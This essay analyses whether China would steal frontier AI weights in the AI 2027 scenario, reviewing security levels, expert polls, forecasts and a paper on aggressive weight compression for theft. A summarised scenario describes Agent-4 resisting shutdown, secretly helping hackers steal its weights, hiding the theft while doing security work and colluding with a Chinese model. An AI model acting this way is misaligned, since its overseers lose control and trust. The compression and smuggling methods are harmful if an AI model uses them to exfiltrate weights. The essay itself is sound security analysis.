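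China's leaders seem to be taking superintelligence more seriously. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that in mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the danger to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies also talk openly about self-improving AI, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not yet in AI far beyond it.

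In AI 2027, China's leaders order the theft because they believe that faster AI research will decide the race, so their beliefs matter more than how Chinese AI development is organised. China's intelligence agencies could still steal the weights if the country had six competing developers. But the government would have to choose which developer received them, and none would have half the nation's AI chips to run them on. American retaliation would also hit ordinary company data centres instead of a fortified site. Each of these problems would make a detected theft less attractive than it is in the story.

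Relations between the two governments have also differed from the scenario, in which the United States does not respond to China's interest in an arms control treaty in August 2027. On 20 November 2026 President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on joint guardrails for AI, according to jacquesthibs, although China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

### The lead, the chips and the locks

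The scenario's estimate of the American lead has held up well. Using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the AI Futures Project found a gap of about seven months in August 2026, close to the scenario's six. The gap may be larger if unreleased American models are counted. The group also thought that 12 per cent was still a reasonable guess at China's share of the world's AI computing power, though it said it had no precise figure.

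The scenario was wrong about competition within the United States. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of the forecast's first year, estimated a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. A thief in 2026 therefore has several targets with models of similar value.

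Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences are no better than OpenBrain's. In August the AI Futures Project judged that the two companies did not deserve the security level 3 that the story gives OpenBrain, because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents, a threat that RAND's classes of attacker do not clearly cover. The group added that the weights might be better protected than the companies' other assets. The Financial Times account from December, which put both companies at or just below level 3, fits this judgement.

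An anonymous poll of professionals at AI security workshops, included in Dean's supplement, found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean took this as a sign that current security falls far short of stopping such a theft. People who attend these workshops are likely to be more worried than most, and the question covered any theft, whether or not the thief expects to be detected.

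### The authors' changing dates

The value of the stolen weights depends on how much AI has sped up research, and estimates of that have moved both down and up. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but the research speed-up was behind, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In July they raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts it at 70 to 90 per cent.

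The authors also publish median forecast dates for an AI milestone. Through most of 2026 this was full automation of coding, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates forward by more than a year, and the August update moved them again. By November the authors were forecasting a more advanced milestone, a superhuman AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

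| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The jump in November came mainly from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4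 per cent.

If METR's figures are right, the leading American developer is now five months ahead of the scenario, at the point OpenBrain reaches in April 2027, two months after the theft. In the scenario, China's leaders order the theft once a model can greatly speed up AI research, and by this measure such a model already exists. The organisation of Chinese AI, however, still looks more like the scenario's early 2026. If the Chinese government tried to steal the weights today, it would be targeting a more valuable model than Agent-2, but would be less prepared to use it or to withstand the response.

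The November update also contains the group's latest judgement on theft. If an American company soon builds a superhuman AI researcher, the group thinks China could probably take the recipe for training it, and possibly the weights as well. This describes what China could do and does not predict that it will. The wording also implies that China is more likely to be able to steal the recipe, which would be the less conspicuous theft, than the weights.

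## How many chances would an attacker have?

A state that expects many chances can steal this year's model and come back for the next one. It will want to stay hidden, because detection could prevent every later theft. If it expects only one chance, it has no later thefts to protect, so it can accept being detected.

In *AI 2027*, China expects one chance partly because it expects OpenBrain to notice the theft and tighten its security. A quieter theft might therefore have left China more chances. But OpenBrain was about to face stricter security requirements in its defence contract anyway, so China might not have got a second chance even if the first theft had gone unnoticed. The number of chances therefore depends on how fast defences improve and how long each theft takes.

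### The forecast behind the single theft

Dean rates a company's weights security level (WSL) by whether its defences would hold for two months against the matching class of attacker. A company can therefore reach a level just by slowing thieves down, since a theft that took three months wouldn't count against its rating. Stealing a 10-terabyte (TB) model in two months would mean copying an average of 5 TB a month, or about 1.9 megabytes (MB) per second.

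Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 of their employees could work with the weights. He thought Google might already be at WSL3. He expected little change in 2025, when companies gained more from giving researchers broad access than from locking the weights away. His figures for the two fictional companies run as follows:

| Date | Size of frontier weights | OpenBrain's WSL | DeepCent's WSL |
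|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1–2 TB | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 5 | 5 |

The weights shrink after April 2027 because Dean expects automated research to produce more efficient models. Smaller weights would help a thief, since a file half the size takes half as long to copy. The sizes don't quite match the story, in which Agent-2 takes up only about 3 TB in February 2027.

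Dean's estimate of 12 months from WSL3 to WSL5 rests on thin evidence. In January 2025 he polled ten people at an online session on AI security. They gave a 33 per cent chance that the American government would raise security to WSL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen an AI with strong hacking skills. Dean based his 12-month estimate on this. The group also gave a 42 per cent chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project, would reach WSL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards because AI progress and government involvement come early in the scenario.

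The same ten people gave only a 47 per cent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, Washington would find out within a month. Dean raised this figure too, because he expected the government to be watching closely by then. If the ten were right, China's planners in the story were too sure that their theft would be discovered quickly.

The strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030 comes from a larger poll, answered by 27 of the 30 participants at a Berkeley workshop in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed with that prediction, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a government could bring a whole frontier project to level 5 in under six months, even if it spent more than $100 billion on AI security, while six thought it could.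 The polls support the claim that states can steal weights, but none of the questions Dean reports concerned a second theft, so they don't support the claim that a state could do it only once.

### Why China does not steal Agent-3

In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres after Agent-2 is stolen. *AI 2027* puts the next model, Agent-3, at about 10 TB "at full precision" and estimates that stealing it the same way would take over three months.

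A 90-day upload implies a limit of roughly 1.3 MB per second, or 111 gigabytes (GB) a day. The thieves who took Agent-2 moved each part of about 100 GB in two minutes. Under the new limit, each part would take almost 22 hours. At that speed, a thief who made no effort to hide could not finish before the company responded to an alarm, so a theft over the network would have to stay hidden for three months at a company already on its guard.

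In the scenario, the limit might not hold, because China could still mount a more invasive, top-priority operation (RAND's OC5). American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see the preparations in time. Their confidence seems hard to justify, since they failed to stop the previous theft and a Chinese spy keeps working inside OpenBrain until August.

The limit is also loose. RAND's 2024 report suggested a limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year for level 4. OpenBrain gets level 4 for a limit about 80 times as high.

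### The dispute over repeat thefts

In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice. The reader argued that China already had insiders who knew the company's systems, and that it could also copy abilities by distillation.

One of the scenario's authors conceded that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and said it had been a toss-up whether to include one. The team settled on a single theft mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another harder and slower to prepare, and because China was by then only two to three months behind and so had less to gain.

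The second reason is weaker than it looks. The lag is only two months, but by August 2027 the American AIs speed up algorithmic research two and a half times as much as the Chinese ones, so a country in China's position would still gain a great deal from a newer model.

In a more detailed reply, a reviewer who had commented on the scenario before its release found it vaguely plausible that OpenBrain could reach level 5 by December 2027 with help from AI labour. The reviewer had become less optimistic about upload limits, because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models that got more of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Stronger compression also looked possible. The reviewer now guessed that China would have carried out a second theft, taking at least the results of this later training and probably the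 full weights. A single theft remained plausible but less likely.

The reviewer pointed out that OpenBrain builds just three main models before December 2027, so the two sides disagree only about whether China steals one, two or three of them. Operations that take months can happen only a few times in that period. If AI progress were slower, a state could prepare more thefts, but defenders would also have more time to finish their work.

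### Compressing weights for theft

Later experiments supported the reviewer's doubts about compression. Developers already make models cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer bits, which can shrink a model to about a quarter of its size with little loss. But they need the compressed model to run well immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested how much smaller the file can become if the thief is willing to do this.

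The method divides the weights into small groups and clusters similar groups. The compressed file stores a typical example of each cluster and, for every group, a reference to the nearest example. Further rounds correct some of the remaining error. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and retrains the model to recover its abilities.

Brown and colleagues tested the whole process on two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compression ratios below are relative to 16-bit weights.

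| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues got their main result by compressing the smaller model about 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per weight, though they describe it as 16-fold compression with minimal loss. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original was trained on, the compressed copy scored only 1.6 points below the original. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

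Exam scores understate the damage, however. The same copy's average error in predicting ordinary text (log loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose by about half. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain much of the loss.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is even weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, to 0.1 bits per weight, a ratio of 160, and found that the rebuilt weights were numerically close to the originals. They take this as a sign that larger models compress better, which would make frontier models easier to steal. But they didn't run full evaluations on that model, and a model whose weights are close to the originals on average can still perform poorly. They also didn't test long programming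 or research tasks, the skills that China steals Agent-2 for.

To see what compression does for a thief, Brown and colleagues modelled a hidden theft from a public AI service, with the weights concealed in its ordinary output. In simplified form, the theft takes

*T* = *cM* / *L* days,

where *M* is the size of the weights, *c* is the fraction left after compression and *L* is how much the thief can smuggle out per day. If *p* is the daily chance of detection, the thief finishes unseen with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

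They assumed a 3.6 TB model, 32-fold compression and a daily detection risk of 0.1 per cent. At the highest smuggling rate they considered for a text service, about 600 MB a day, the full file would take more than 16 years to smuggle out, and the thief would have about one chance in 400 of finishing. The compressed file would take about six months, with an 83 per cent chance of success. If the service also produced images, the thief could hide far more data, and compression would cut the time from about four months to less than four days.

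The detection risk of 0.1 per cent a day favours the thief, because it assumes someone careful enough to keep the risk low and leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which might raise an alarm. The model also counts any detection as failure, so it describes a thief who depends on secrecy.

### Ninety days, six days or one

The same formula shows how compression would affect OpenBrain's limit of 1.3 MB per second. The last column uses an illustrative daily detection risk of 5 per cent because OpenBrain is on alert after the first theft.

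| Compression of Agent-3 | File | Copying time | Chance of finishing unseen (0.1% daily risk) | Chance of finishing unseen (5% daily risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 TB | 90 days | 91% | 1% |
| 4 times | 2.5 TB | 22.5 days | 98% | 32% |
| 16 times | 625 GB | 5.6 days | 99% | 75% |
| 100 times | 100 GB | 22 hours | over 99% | 95% |

These figures are for 16 bits per weight, the assumed meaning of "full precision". But Dean's own table lists 10 TB as the size at eight bits. If so, the last two ratios would be half as large, and the copying would take about 11 days or nearly two days.

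OpenBrain's quick fix was supposed to delay a theft by three months, but 16-fold compression would cut that to less than a week. If frontier models compress as well as the smallest test model did, China would have little reason to think it has only one chance under an upload limit this loose. OpenBrain would have to prevent a second attempt by other means, such as finding the insiders and closing the route they used.

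A state that can compress the weights well also has more reason to steal them quietly, particularly if it hopes to return. Six days of copying is short for a thief who stays hidden but far too long for one who has set off an alarm. OpenBrain, for example, noticed the loss of Agent-2 the same morning. Copying would take as little as a day only at about 100-fold compression, when a noisy thief might gamble on a slow response. Compression would have made little difference to the theft of Agent-2, because the connections were still fast and the copying took less than an hour.

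To restore the 90 days, OpenBrain would have to cut its limit to about 80 kilobytes (KB) per second if the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, or 13 KB per second if the thief could compress them 100-fold. RAND's figure of 5 per cent of the model's size a year comes to about 16 KB per second for a 10 TB model. At that rate, the theft would take 15 months with 16-fold compression and about ten weeks with 100-fold.

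Such a limit is hard to combine with a popular product. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. For 100 million users, this adds up to 3 TB a day, as much data as all of Agent-2. A developer can compress the answers or send them through separate machines, but it cannot hold all its outgoing traffic to a few kilobytes per second. Very low limits are more practical for a model used only by the company's own researchers, as Agent-2 was when China stole it.

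Brown and colleagues tried three other defences. One was to train the weights to be harder to compress, which raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another was to transform the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. This gave better protection, but a thief could undo at least part of the transformation.

They preferred the third, a forensic watermark, which makes tiny changes to the weights that record when and where the developer made that copy. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and the mark was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since their own repair of a compressed model used about 800 times as many tokens. They also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

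A watermark can help establish which copy leaked and who has it, but only if investigators get hold of the stolen weights. That would be unlikely if DeepCent ran the model inside its sealed site at Tianwan. A watermark also doesn't slow a theft, so it adds only a small risk for a state that already expects detection and is ready to deny everything.

### Defences in late 2026

Dean expected the leading American developer to be slightly above WSL3 by December 2026. The security reviews that the Financial Times described that month suggest he was close. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. Both judgements are rough, but together they suggest that security improved by at most about one level in a year and a half.

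Anthropic says its defences are not meant to stop strong state attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced the company's current standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but that same month Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The Chinese theft in *AI 2027* relies on insiders of this kind.

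In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed ten main controls on access to its weights. One limits outgoing bandwidth and is meant to make transferring multi-terabyte files slower and easier to notice. Others require a second employee to approve access to the weights, or allow only approved software on staff devices. The report doesn't give the bandwidth limit, which would determine whether a theft takes hours or months.

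According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop states that use new chains of zero-days. It expected the problem to get worse because it was adding computing power from providers with uneven security and attackers' capabilities were improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights would also become more attractive as Anthropic closed other ways of copying its models.

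An incident in the same account suggests how quickly a developer might react. In April, contractors at outside data-labelling firms obtained a key to Mythos Preview and had access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. They never had access to the weights, which Anthropic guards more closely. But even a 90-minute response would have been too slow to interrupt the copying of Agent-2, which took less than an hour, and a compressed Agent-3 would take less than two weeks to copy.

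Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for all developers, which go beyond what Anthropic has achieved itself. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they include RAND's level 4. He objected that if safety requires level 4 of the whole industry, anything less at Anthropic must be insufficient too.

Stronger isolation is still at the prototype stage. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, including in environments cut off from outside networks, to measure the loss of productivity, but had mostly left out the matching physical protection. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon and to complete most of a long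 list of security improvements by July 2027. But it also thought AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the weights could become much more valuable before those improvements are finished.

Level 5 is further away. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March for a task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. They want companies to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start work on buildings and hardware years ahead to make that possible.

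Their design keeps the weights in sealed enclaves, with hardware that caps outgoing data even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, which is why OpenBrain keeps its fast internal links after the first theft. Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that developers will otherwise need different controls. Better compression and smaller models both make this condition harder to meet.

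Government standards are at a similarly early stage. In July, NIST, the American standards agency, held a workshop with talks on the level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). It also published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats to AI data centres and gaps in their defences.

If these dates hold, no American developer will be able to plausibly claim that it can stop a determined state until at least 2028, a year later than in Dean's forecast. Several generations of models could appear before then, and unlike in *AI 2027*, several companies have models of similar value. A detected theft from one company would put the others on guard without closing every route into them, while an undetected theft might leave them all as exposed as before.

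## Three other accounts of Chinese theft and what they say about detection

In *AI 2027*, China's agencies go ahead with the theft even though they expect OpenBrain to notice. Other accounts of China stealing from American AI developers are much less definite about whether China expects to be detected, and the best known hardly discusses detection.

### Theft on the eve of an intelligence explosion

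In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that the United States was leaving its most important technology unprotected. He had just left OpenAI. He has said that the company dismissed him after he sent its board a memo about security (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). He now runs an investment fund that could profit if governments followed some of his advice.

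In 2024, Aschenbrenner considered the theft of algorithmic secrets urgent, and predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought the theft of weights mattered little at that point, because China would gain little from GPT-4 without knowing how it was made. He expected it to matter once a model could do the work of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing such a model's weights just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. China could immediately put copies of the model to work and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. He thinks any American lead would vanish. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the theft only narrows the lead, because DeepCent is short of chips. Aschenbrenner is less confident that chips and power would limit China, since he thinks it may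 be able to build bigger data centres than the United States. If he is right, stolen weights would be more useful to China than they are in *AI 2027*.

Aschenbrenner expects intelligence agencies to make AI their top priority eventually and to "pay any cost" to get into the laboratories. He imagines China spending billions of dollars, employing thousands of people and perhaps sending special forces. A commando raid would be nearly impossible to hide, and a government that would really "pay any cost" should be willing to accept exposure, but he never draws that conclusion. A large budget can also pay for better concealment, and several of the feats he cites to show what states can do depended on secrecy, including finding dozens of software flaws a year that take an average of seven years to come to light.

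Aschenbrenner's one detailed example is also of a thief who tried to stay hidden. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied secret AI code and sent it out of the company's network by a method that helped him "evade immediate detection", according to his indictment. Aschenbrenner thinks the authorities caught Ding only because he was careless later, for example by promptly starting companies in China. He takes the case as proof that stealing from Google without detection is easy, which implies that a thief could get the weights without accepting detection.

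Aschenbrenner's chapter on security describes the race that would follow a theft, in which the United States would have to rush through its own intelligence explosion with little time for safety. It doesn't describe how the United States would punish the theft. He writes that a lead of one or two years would leave room to get safety right, but a lead of one or two months would not. He also writes that if superintelligence is close and adequate security is years away, the country must choose, before any theft, between pressing on, which would in effect hand the model to China, and waiting, which would risk losing its lead.

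A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to take the weights if it made them its top priority, and that getting the chance down to single digits would require something like a government project. Aschenbrenner was still hopeful because he thought the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped what was at stake, so American companies only had to improve their security faster than China increased its efforts.

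### How the espionage forecasts have fared

Readers disagree about how well these forecasts have held up. In March 2026 Jamie Harris asked the AI model Claude to check the essay's main claims and Google's Gemini to criticise the results. The resulting review, *How did Leopold do?* (2026), counts espionage among the details that Aschenbrenner got right. One reader objected that China had not launched a state-sponsored cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets. Another replied that the public wouldn't necessarily have evidence of one by now.

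The public evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast is fairly weak. An American court convicted Ding in January 2026, but he took the code in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast. His case shows that the threat was real, but it doesn't show that the threat grew as Aschenbrenner predicted.

Dubach, who is more critical, writes that China caught up by reproducing American advances from published papers and reverse engineering, not by stealing weights. He says the essay correctly predicted that the technology would spread but "identified the wrong channel". The criticism is fair for the essay's forecast about secrets, because Aschenbrenner thought leaked methods were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. It is less fair for weights, which he expected to become worth stealing only when AI could automate research.

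He forecast that algorithmic breakthroughs would leak within two years, a period that ended in June 2026. No reviewer has shown that such a leak happened, but the public record would look much the same if a theft had succeeded and stayed hidden. His forecast is therefore hard to refute, whereas a forecast of conspicuous theft would be much easier to check.

A June 2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), doesn't grade the espionage forecast. Its author, who wrote it with a lot of help from AI, marks Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that open-weight models would fade, and estimates that the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the closed frontier. On that estimate, securing the weights would give the United States a few months' advantage but could not keep the abilities from China permanently. One commenter thought the open models were much further behind,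 too far to make the race less urgent.

If the scorecard is right, a thief who accepts detection risks a diplomatic crisis to avoid waiting a few months. That could still be worthwhile just before an intelligence explosion, when a few months might decide the race, but at most other times it would not be.

The best-documented copying so far has also been secretive. The NSA, CISA and the FBI found that the Chinese companies distilling American models spread their requests across many providers so that no single provider would notice the pattern.

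There is better evidence that China's intelligence services are paying attention to frontier models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Aschenbrenner had singled out the same ministry as the opponent American laboratories were not ready to face. But Chen was warning about threats to China, and the first of his six concerns was political and ideological security. Chen's article shows that the ministry follows individual American models, but not that stealing them is a top priority.

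### Hidden spies and deniable sabotage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, gives a more detailed account of Chinese espionage. It examines how the American government could build superintelligence without China stealing or crippling it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and people who had run state cyber operations. They also toured a data centre with a team of former operators to look for weaknesses.

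They conclude that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. They also repeat that insiders told them, during their earlier investigation from 2022 to early 2024, that states were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. If that is true, weight theft was routine at least three years before the single theft in *AI 2027*.

The published support for this claim is thin. The insiders are anonymous, and one of them passed on a running joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because "probably" everything it did was being spied on. Harris and Harris say later events justified the insiders' concerns, but the public cases they cite include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, the theft of code from Google and a stolen Microsoft encryption key, none of which is a theft of model weights.

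The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a thief gets only one chance. If insiders knew that thefts were happening regularly, somebody had noticed them, and the thieves had continued. Detection would then have done the thieves very little harm. The insiders may instead have seen how weak the security was and assumed that thefts were happening.

Much of the report is about data centre equipment. Many components come from China, and Harris and Harris worry that some contain back doors for spying or sabotage. They single out a type of small chip that monitors a server's hardware and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply, and Harris and Harris expect that Chinese intelligence is already targeting it.

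Harris and Harris also think some states may be able to read weights from the electromagnetic or other signals that hardware gives off, but the one demonstration they could describe only reconstructed a small model's architecture from the power its hardware used. Others have argued that such signals carry too little data to reveal weights. All of these methods suit a patient thief who wants to stay hidden.

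The closest thing to a theft scenario in the report is a footnote. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that the following was a very real possibility:

1. An American laboratory gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. China sabotages the laboratory's further progress, probably in a disguised or deniable way.
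4. Chinese companies finish the job with the stolen technology.

The footnote doesn't specify whether China takes weights, methods or both, or whether the laboratory notices the theft. It does suggest that China could keep a stolen copy from going out of date by using sabotage to hold the victim back while China caught up.

One former special forces operator thought that such an attack could cost less than $20,000 and destroy a key component of a data centre that Harris and Harris value at $2 billion. The centre's security lead expected repairs to take at least six months and perhaps a year.

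But sabotage makes it hard to keep a theft secret. When a leading data centre fails just as its owner approaches superintelligence, investigators will look for other signs of an attack and may find the theft. The Chinese planners in the footnote would accept that risk and count on doubt about who was responsible. Harris and Harris give two reasons why this doubt might last: Russia may have enough hardware to run a stolen frontier model, which makes it another suspect, and states often train or support criminal groups.

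The American government might also be slow to respond. Harris and Harris write that the government doesn't spy on American companies and that China may at times know more than American officials about OpenAI's latest advances. Officials would probably depend on the company to tell them about a theft.

Because perfect security is impossible, Harris and Harris want defences good enough to make attacks on AI infrastructure attributable, so that attackers face a credible threat of retaliation. Their recommendation concerns attacks that disable data centres, but it would apply to theft too. It would work well against a state that depends on staying anonymous, but only the retaliation itself could deter one that already expects detection.

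### A stolen model under a new name

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) is a variation on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with two main changes. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. It keeps the original dates so that readers can see the effect of those changes.

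The first theft takes place between January and April 2027, when DeepCent is more than six months behind. China's spies in all three American companies report what Agent-2 can do, and the leadership then orders its hackers to steal the weights. They succeed, though the theft is "not subtle".

The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three companies and putting new security requirements in their contracts. The companies comply, but they care more about staying ahead of each other. The scenario mentions no retaliation against China for this theft, not even cyberattacks like those the President orders in *AI 2027*.

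DeepCent starts adapting Agent-2 for release as its own model, "Deep-1", whereas in *AI 2027* it keeps the stolen model for its own research. The new scenario doesn't explain the change, but a product could bring in customers and money that the American companies are also competing for. DeepCent also has less to gain from hiding the model than it would after an undetected theft, because Washington already knows. The new name suggests that DeepCent still doesn't want to admit where the model came from. A release would make the origin harder to deny, because outsiders could compare Deep-1 with Agent-2.

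DeepCent also uses Deep-1 internally. By October the model handles the company's security, writes its training code and decides which experiments to run. A thief can both sell a stolen model and use it to speed up research.

China then steals again. In September, as in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers begin to distrust Agent-4, which expects to be shut down. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, and Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, so it lets the next one succeed to gain computing power and an ally elsewhere. The hackers use an approach similar to the one that worked on Agent-2, unaware that they have help. Agent-4 covers their tracks, and nobody at OpenBrain notices.

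The first theft was so conspicuous that the hackers may well have expected to be detected the second time too. Whether OpenBrain noticed depended more on the AI guarding its network than on the hackers' method. In *AI 2027*, a copy of Agent-1 raises the alarm about the stolen Agent-2, while here a more capable AI in a similar job hides the theft. Companies that use AI to watch for intruders therefore also depend on that AI's loyalty.

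The second theft contradicts the assumption in *AI 2027* that China may get only one chance. Even after the government has strengthened security at all three companies, China gets the weights of a much better model. But China needs Agent-4's help to do it, so the scenario doesn't show that hackers could repeat the theft on their own.

The undetected theft changes far more than the detected theft of Agent-2. Agent-4 and Deep-1 secretly join forces, and Agent-4's insights improve the Chinese model so much that the United States falls behind for the first time. American intelligence notices DeepCent's sudden improvement but doesn't realise that theft caused it. Later Agent-4 leaks its own weights worldwide, and the United States threatens any government that runs them with public condemnation, expulsion of its diplomats and wide trade restrictions. In this story, Washington threatens much harsher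 punishment for running a dangerous model than it imposed on China for the ordinary theft of Agent-2.

Steven, the scenario's main author, said its events were what he thought most likely. Kokotajlo found the political upheaval and the treaty that ends it slightly too fast and too optimistic, though he had often seen similar turns in tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events, and the theft of Agent-2 comes from their earlier story. The two scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that China would carry out such a theft.

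### Exercises that test the response

Tabletop exercises could provide more independent evidence, but the published ones mostly deal with other crises. RAND ran two relevant series in which participants played senior officials advising the President. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), four groups faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not at first attribute. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

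The participants' plans for responding to an attack by China, by terrorists and by a rogue AI were incompatible, so they put great weight on fast attribution. Uncertainty about who was responsible could also give a state that has conspicuously stolen weights some days to use the model before Washington settles on a response.

The other series began with news that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had reached it and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in the six groups it describes, participants who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. That belief could lead China to steal weights even if it expected to be detected.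 If American officials shared the belief, they would probably retaliate more harshly than they do in either of the AI Futures Project's scenarios.

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, ran an exercise on cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. In *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the American side against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. A similar agent could simulate a decision to steal weights, but it might be too willing to accept detection, because the documented operations used to train it are the ones that somebody discovered.

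Anthropic published two scenarios for American and Chinese AI in 2028. It attributes China's position close behind the frontier to evasion of chip export controls and distillation, and wants the government to act on both.

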